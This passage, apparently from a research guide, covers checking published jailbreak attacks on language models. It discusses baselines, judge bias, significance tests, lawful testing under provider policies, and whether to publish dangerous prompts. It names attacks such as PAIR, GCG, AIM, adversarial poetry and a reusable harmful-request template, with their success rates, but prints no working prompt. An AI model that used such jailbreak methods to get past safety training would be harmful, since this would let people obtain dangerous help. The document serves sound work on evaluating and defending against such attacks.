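Every rerun should include the plain requests, sent with the same settings and the same number of attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a single-attempt baseline, to separate the effect of the attack's wording from the effect of the extra attempts. For a test on transcripts, the equivalent is to mix responses to plain requests into the sample that raters label.

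Readers can check their set-up by running a known older attack. If that attack also falls well short of its published rate on the same target, the set-up is probably at fault. If it performs as expected, the shortfall more likely comes from the new attack or from how the reader ran it. DeepInception is a convenient choice because it uses a fixed template with no search, and Fang and colleagues closely matched its published rate.

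The reader also needs a second judge that wasn't used to build the attack. An attack that revises its prompt until a model scores the response as a success tends to find responses that the model scores wrongly. If the same model also does the final scoring, those errors count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that Qwen3-30B had both roles in their test of PAIR, and they advise separating the roles where possible.

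### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a paper reports success on 45 of 50 goals (90%) and a rerun succeeds on 32 of 40 (80%). The two-proportion test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the two success rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of goals, and *p̂* is the rate for both tests combined. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 is too large to put down to chance. The table also shows a worse rerun, with 26 successes:

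| | Rerun gets 32 of 40 | Rerun gets 26 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the published 90% | 10 points | 25 points |
| Combined rate | 77/90 = 0.856 | 71/90 = 0.789 |
| Expected chance variation | 0.075 | 0.087 |
| *z* | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 18% | 0.4% |

The drop to 32 successes could be due to chance, but this doesn't confirm the published rate. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the attack could be as strong as the paper reports or much weaker. With 40 goals, *z* passes 1.96 only if the rerun gets 29 or fewer successes. Detecting a real drop from 90% to 80% four times out of five would take about 200 goals in each test.

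The formula assumes that the two sets of goals are separate. If the reader reran 40 of the paper's own 50 goals, it is better to compare the outcomes goal by goal with McNemar's test, which requires the original result for each goal. Suppose the original attack succeeded on 38 of those 40, and the rerun failed on six of the 38 and changed nothing else, again giving 32 successes. If the attack had not really changed, each changed outcome would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all six going the same way would be only 3%. The total would also be 32 if eight goals changed to failures and two changed to successes, but a split at least that uneven has a probability of 11%.

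Using different goals can also change the success rate, because some goals are harder than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds on easy goals and succeeds on half of the hard ones. It would be expected to succeed on 45 of 50 goals if 40 were easy and 10 were hard, but on 26 of 40 if 12 were easy and 28 were hard. The choice of goals would then account for the entire *z* of 2.9. The test also can't detect a difference between judges, which would shift one of the rates regardless of the number of goals.

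### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the gap is too large for chance, it helps to check the possible causes in a fixed order:

1. **Snapshot.** Compare the exact model name, file revision and precision. If the plain requests also succeed at a different rate from the paper's baseline, the attack is unlikely to be the only cause.
2. **Message format.** Print everything the program sends, including the hidden markers, and look for a missing system prompt, a wrong end-of-turn marker or an inserted date.
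3. **Attempt budget.** Count the responses for each goal, including retries and failed calls, and check which of them went to the judge.
4. **Judge.** Run the judge on the authors' saved responses and compare the verdicts one by one. A reader who has already done this with the transcripts can skip it.
5. **Template.** Compare the attack text with the original, character by character.

The model and message format come early because an error in either affects every later result. The template comes last because it is tempting to reword it until the rate matches, and a reader who does that is testing a new attack and learns nothing about the published one. The same checks are worth doing when the rerun's rate is far above the published rate.

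If none of this explains the gap, the older attack works normally, and the rerun stays at 26 of 40, the reader can conclude that the claim does not hold under the conditions the paper states. The authors may still have got 45 of 50 with a setting they didn't record. But anyone who follows the paper should not expect 90%, and this finding is worth publishing with the exact conditions of the rerun.

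A reader can conclude less if the test conditions differ from the paper's. If a reader rebuilds the prompts from the paper's description and the attack fails, that shows only that those guesses didn't work. If the attack fails on a different model, that may show only that it doesn't transfer to that model.

### Safe and lawful testing

Downloadable models are the safest targets. Maple and colleagues used only these in the MLCommons benchmark, partly because companies' terms may prohibit attacks on hosted models and partly to control who kept the prompts. Running the model locally is better than renting access to it, because a hosting service can change what it offers. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten selected models this way. A downloadable model's licence may also prohibit benchmarking, though none of theirs did.

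A reader can do much of the debugging without harmful requests. They can plant a random secret in the system prompt, as Evertz and colleagues did, or instruct the model to refuse maths problems, as Nikolić and colleagues did. These tests show whether the attack code works, but they can't confirm a published success rate for harmful requests.

Attacking a commercial model usually requires permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow model evaluation and benchmarking, but that permission appears among the rules on training other models and doesn't clearly lift either ban. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, applies to both direct customers and people who use its models through cloud providers. It prohibits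 jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and Anthropic may suspend or close violators' accounts.

Repeated violations could also affect a reader's colleagues, because OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access. Sending saved harmful responses to a hosted judge could also trigger enforcement, so running the judge locally is safer.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits but must still follow the usage policies. They can appeal if they think a suspension was a mistake. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar grant of $1,000, also without an exemption from the usage policies. It says jailbreak researchers who collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek internal approval, and others can apply to the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding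 weaknesses.

The bounties authorise testing but restrict publication. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a set of biology questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. Its private Bio Bounty Program, announced in July 2026, accepts them, also under a non-disclosure agreement. A reader could use one of these programmes to confirm that a published attack still works but not be allowed to disclose the result.

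Legal protection for this kind of testing is incomplete. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a HackerOne executive, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, warned that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In a 2024 open letter described by Stanford HAI, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a voluntary safe harbour in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of an organisation that has adopted it.

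A reader should leave some goals out of the test. OpenAI notes that testing models with child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated.

Testers should keep harmful responses to the remaining goals in encrypted storage that only they and the raters can open. Raters should know what they will read before they agree to take part, and they should be free to stop at any time, as Gao's raters were.

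## If the prompts are too dangerous to print, how can the claim still be checked?

Researchers who keep jailbreak prompts in encrypted storage are unlikely to print them in a paper. For many jailbreaks, though, the prompt is the method, so nobody outside the team can repeat the test without it. Researchers disagree about whether to publish such prompts anyway, but several compromises let outsiders check part of a claim without making the attack public.

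### Reasons to withhold

The danger is greatest with a reusable template, into which anyone can insert any harmful request. In September 2025, a researcher working on monitoring tools for AI agents was planning to open-source a codebase that generated training data, but then found that a few hours' work could turn one of its prompts into such a template. In later tests on 23 models, each of the nine most vulnerable complied with 84% to 100% of 179 harmful requests when the template was used. The researcher published the success rates but not the prompt, and offered to consider requests from AI safety institutes and the affected companies for an unredacted account.

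If the prompts had been printed, they would have worked immediately, even for unskilled users, on models already in use. Some companies fixed the weakness after the researcher reported it, but others released new models without fixing it, so waiting for every company to respond could have meant waiting indefinitely.

Bisconti and colleagues gave a similar reason for withholding the 20 poems behind their 62% success rate. They told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share, but also that writing it was "probably easier than one might think" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). Landymore reports in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* that Matteo Prandi, a team member, described the poems to The Verge as something "almost everybody can do".

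If almost anyone can write a working poem, hiding these 20 won't stop a determined attacker, though it may stop a casual one who would only copy and paste. But the team could have reported how it chose the poems and how often prose versions succeeded, without printing the poems themselves.

*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), a study of attacks written in Chinese dialects, offers a checklist for deciding what to release. It recommends publishing aggregate results and the scripts that calculate them, using only harmless prompts as examples, and withholding working prompts and harmful responses. It also recommends controlling access to high-risk materials, planning how to notify companies about severe new weaknesses, and stating in the documentation that the fault lies with the models, not with people who speak the dialects. Xu acknowledges that withholding the prompts limits exact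 reproducibility.

### Reasons to publish

Chao and colleagues committed to publishing the jailbreak prompts behind JailbreakBench's results, and shared them with leading AI companies before making them public.

They argued that this would add little risk because the code for most attacks was already public, so attackers could generate prompts themselves. That is true of attacks that search for a prompt automatically, but there may be no code that generates a handwritten template.

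They also pointed out that most of the information in the responses was available through search engines. This is a good reason not to worry much about responses to the benchmark's 100 goals, but it is less reassuring about a reusable template, which an attacker could apply to other requests and to newer, more capable models.

Finally, Chao and colleagues expected the prompts to help developers, who can train models to resist known jailbreaks. A public archive is open to everyone working on defences, including people who would be missed if copies were shared privately. They used the archived prompts to compare several defences and found, for example, that a filter for unnatural text was effective only against GCG. Other researchers were using the prompts within two months of the preliminary release. Chao and colleagues caution that reusing old prompts is perhaps the simplest test of a defence,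 since a real attacker would adapt to the defence.

Publishing an attack may also lead companies to block it. After GCG's release, its success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. AIM, a popular handwritten template, failed on every goal on those models, and Chao and colleagues suspect OpenAI had patched it because it was so well known. But a patch doesn't reach models people have already downloaded, and AIM still worked on Vicuna.

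Printing a prompt is less risky when it is already in circulation. *Blind Compliance* (2026) relates jailbreaking to coercive control, a pattern of domination studied in abusive relationships. It reproduces a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it, because the analysis depends on the wording. The researchers reasoned that such prompts already spread freely in jailbreaking communities but had received little study elsewhere, so the paper was more likely to help security researchers than attackers.

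A common objection to withholding prompts is that others can rebuild an attack from its description. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, but their system used the exact prompt text it found in papers and repositories, so this is little evidence that attacks can be rebuilt when their prompts are withheld. Fang and colleagues also warn that turning published attacks into working code may make misuse easier, which suggests that withholding the ready-to-use version can be worthwhile even when the general idea is public.

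### Different claims need different evidence

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay in the ICLR Blogposts series, Rando questions whether many of these papers are worth writing. Rando argues that most report slightly higher success rates from variations on known weaknesses, such as a new fictional scenario or encoding, and that researchers should instead look for new kinds of failure, for example by breaking a defence that its creators claim is robust.

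The essay includes objections from colleagues that incremental papers can bring people into the field and build knowledge that later leads to a breakthrough, and that researchers are not good judges of their own work's importance. Rando largely accepts both points but still thinks most people could find a more promising problem.

Rando's argument is about which research to do, but it is also useful for deciding whether to release prompts. A team needs only a few successes, verified by a trusted outsider, to show that a supposedly robust defence can fail. If the team instead claims that a new attack beats an old one by five percentage points, it needs accurate rates for both, and readers need enough detail to check the prompts, attempts and judge. When a paper claims only a five-point improvement and withholds its prompts, readers learn of no new weakness and can't verify the improvement.

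### Totals, excerpts and harmless examples

Even aggregate results can reveal a problem. In Xu's study, an automated search succeeded on 98% to 100% of goals against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-4o, the main judge, rated each response from 0 to 5. The program multiplied the rating by 20, added 20 points if the response passed a keyword check, and counted a total of 80 as a success, so a response rated only 3 could count if it passed the keyword check.

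Xu describes this threshold as a rating of 4 out of 5, but with the keyword bonus a 3 is enough. Two judges scored a sample of 303 responses that included plain requests as well as attacks. GPT-4o's ratings gave about 157 successes with the bonus but only roughly 15, about 5% of the sample, without it. About nine in ten of the successes must therefore have been rated exactly 3.

The other judge, Qwen-Max, gave about 45% of the same sample a 4 or a 5. Someone with the responses could have people label them and see which judge came closer to those labels. A reader with only the totals can see that the near-100% rate depends on the bonus but can't tell how harmful the responses were.

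A redacted transcript shows a prompt or response with the dangerous parts removed. Landymore quotes the opening of one response from the poetry study, in which a model promises a detailed description of how to produce weapons-grade plutonium. The quote shows that the model didn't begin with a refusal, but readers can't tell from it whether the model went on to give the description, or whether the description was correct. When Souly and colleagues read full responses, they found that the alarming excerpt in the paper on the Scots Gaelic attack was misleading in this way.

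Authors also choose which excerpts to print. A random sample is better evidence than the most striking example, especially if each transcript includes the model's warnings and refusals and marks the length of every cut. Readers could then see how often the model stopped partway through complying, though they would still have to trust the authors about the missing text.

A harmless equivalent of a prompt replaces the dangerous request with a safe one. Bisconti and colleagues published one, a poem about baking, which WIRED reprinted. It shows what the attack looks like, but models answer baking questions anyway, so getting a cake recipe with it doesn't show that the attack works. Someone could turn the poem into a test by first instructing a model to refuse baking questions, much as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths. If the model then answered the poem, that would show that the attack can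 get past an instruction in the system prompt, but not safety training.

Xu prints an outline of a typical successful prompt with every slot left empty. Readers can compare its structure with that of other attacks, but they can't run it or use it to check the published success rate.

### Controlled access

Controlled access lets vetted people see the full materials. Yu and colleagues share their harmful responses this way, so anyone who wants to check the human labels against those responses has to request them by email.

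This arrangement lets the authors choose who checks their work. They could refuse a sceptic, or stop answering emails after a few years. USENIX recommends putting sensitive materials in a permanent archive with restricted access, such as Zenodo. This keeps the files from disappearing, although the authors still decide who can open them. It would help if they also published how many access requests they had received and refused.

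Experts with access to the responses can also notice things that automated judges would miss. An expert biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the responses obtained with the reusable template from September 2025. They found that the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the responses still contained extensive, actionable detail on high-risk subjects. A reader who can't see the responses learns much more from this review than from a success rate alone.

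Any copy of a dangerous prompt could leak, including one sent to reviewers. In January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, a website that conferences use to manage submissions. The attacker downloaded PDFs and attachments from about 500 papers submitted to CCS, ACM's main computer security conference, according to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026). The flaw did not let the attacker target a particular paper, and HotCRP has fixed it. Still, if a team had attached a working jailbreak for reviewers, it could have been stolen. A separate folder that requires a login is safer, as long as the login details aren't in the submitted PDF.

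### A rerun by an independent body

An independent body can also run the attack and report the result without publishing the prompts. USENIX offers this for accepted papers. Its 2026 rules let authors apply for the "Results Reproduced" badge even if their materials can't be public. At least two committee members review each submission, and they must keep it confidential and delete their copies afterwards.

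Such a badge would be hard to earn with invented success rates, but it doesn't rule out errors in the authors' judge or goals. The authors should also say whether the committee sent the prompts to the model again or only recalculated the rates from saved labels.

The committee may also test the attack too late, after the company has changed or retired the target model. At USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted materials for this badge only after their papers had been accepted. Authors can prepare for this by saving complete transcripts, testing a downloadable model as well, or, before reporting the attack to the company, asking an outside group to run it.

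### Release after companies have responded

Authors can give companies time to fix a weakness and then publish the prompt. Some security conferences expect authors to notify companies early anyway. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), USENIX asks researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them and warns that it may reject papers whose authors delay without convincing ethical reasons.

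Notifying companies is harder when an attack works on models from many of them. The researcher with the reusable template found that reporting procedures varied widely, that some companies had none, and that overlapping restrictions made it hard to coordinate between companies. USENIX suggests that researchers in this position consider working with an organisation that coordinates disclosures, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

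Once the prompt is public, readers can inspect its wording and test it on downloadable models, but they can't confirm the original rate on a hosted model that the company has since patched. Delaying publication also does little to protect people who run older downloaded models, because the prompt will keep working on those copies.

### Publishing a hash

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string.

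Authors could print the hash of their prompt file in the paper and keep the file private. If they later release the file or show it to a reviewer, anyone who has it can recompute the hash. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the paper appeared. Authors should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm the guess.

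A matching hash doesn't show that the prompts worked, or even that the team sent them to a model. A team could also test 200 prompts and hash only the best 20. Publishing the hash before the experiment would prevent this selection, provided the team then reports the result for every prompt in the file.

Hashing each prompt separately, with its own random string, would allow spot checks. A reviewer could choose three of 20 prompts at random and ask to see and rerun only those. If five of the 20 did not work as reported, the probability of picking at least one of the five would be

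$$1-\frac{15}{20}\times\frac{14}{19}\times\frac{13}{18}\approx 0.60$$

With five prompts instead of three, it would be 81%. A prompt may fail in the rerun by chance, so the reviewer should make as many attempts as the authors did.

Hashes do not seem to be widely used in jailbreak research. The closest common practice is to freeze the materials when authors submit a paper. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 forbids changes after a deadline and strongly encourages official timestamps from the hosting site. Reviewers can use a timestamp to confirm that the files haven't changed during the review, but it doesn't help readers if the authors never release the files.

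### What security conferences require

The most recent rules of three leading security conferences differ mainly in whether authors have to share their materials:

| | USENIX Security 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials at submission | Required, or an explanation | Required, or an explanation | Strongly encouraged |
| Exemption for dangerous materials | Yes, for "adversarial risk" | Yes, if early release of an attack would create risks | None needed, since sharing is voluntary |
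| Changes after the paper deadline | Allowed for three days | Allowed for three days in the second round of submissions | Not allowed |
| Must reviewers read appendices? | Not the optional ones | No | No |

Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), authors who can't publish dangerous materials should still submit them for confidential review if at all possible, and specify which ones will stay private. A jailbreak team that submits to the 2027 conference therefore needs a reason beyond the danger of publishing its prompts to withhold them from reviewers.

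For the 2026 conference, USENIX also had reviewers judge whether an explanation for withholding materials was good enough. If they disagreed with the explanation, the authors had to provide the materials or have the paper rejected. Authors could withhold only the sensitive parts and still had to publish the rest, such as the source code. ACM CCS encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions. Its reviewers may reject a paper if a central claim depends on missing materials and the explanation is unconvincing.

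IEEE S&P relies more on disclosure to companies, which authors must normally complete before the deadline for replying to reviewers. It also publishes a short summary with each accepted paper, listing the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and their remaining concerns. This summary is the first place to check whether anyone asked about missing prompts. For 2026, IEEE S&P also had a committee that evaluated materials for availability, functionality and reproducibility.

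The rule on appendices matters a lot for jailbreak papers, which often put the judge's instructions, the sampling settings and the limit on attempts in an appendix. A paper can be accepted at any of these conferences without a reviewer having read those details, so the basic facts about the target, judge and attempts should be in the main text.

Appendices can also shrink before publication. USENIX does not limit their length at submission but caps the final paper at 20 pages in total, so reviewers may have seen prompts and settings that are missing from the published version.

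USENIX invited replication papers for 2026 but doesn't accept them as a category for 2027. A team that has retested a published jailbreak may therefore need to include the result in a broader study or submit it elsewhere.

Machine learning and language technology conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL, set their own rules, so the security conferences' requirements may not apply. Authors and reviewers should check the current call for papers.

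### Questions for reviewers to ask

A reviewer can ask all of these questions without seeing a dangerous prompt:

| Question for the authors | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| How many prompts did you try before choosing the ones you report? | Reporting only the most successful prompts |
| How often did the plain requests succeed with the same number of attempts? | Crediting the attack with answers the model would have given anyway |
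| How many responses did you score for each model, and how many did you exclude? | Raising the success rate by leaving out blocked or failed requests |
| How many attempts did each attack get, and which responses did the judge see? | Comparing a best-of-K rate with a single-attempt rate |
| How many of the judge's successes did people confirm, and by what definition? | Counting refusals, translations or empty answers as successes |
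| Did anyone with the right expertise check that the harmful answers were correct? | Presenting invented instructions as dangerous information |
| Which snapshot did you test, on what dates, and has the company changed it since? | Applying an old result to a different model with the same name |
| Who outside your team has run the prompts or read the full responses? | Presenting a rate as verified when only the authors have checked it |
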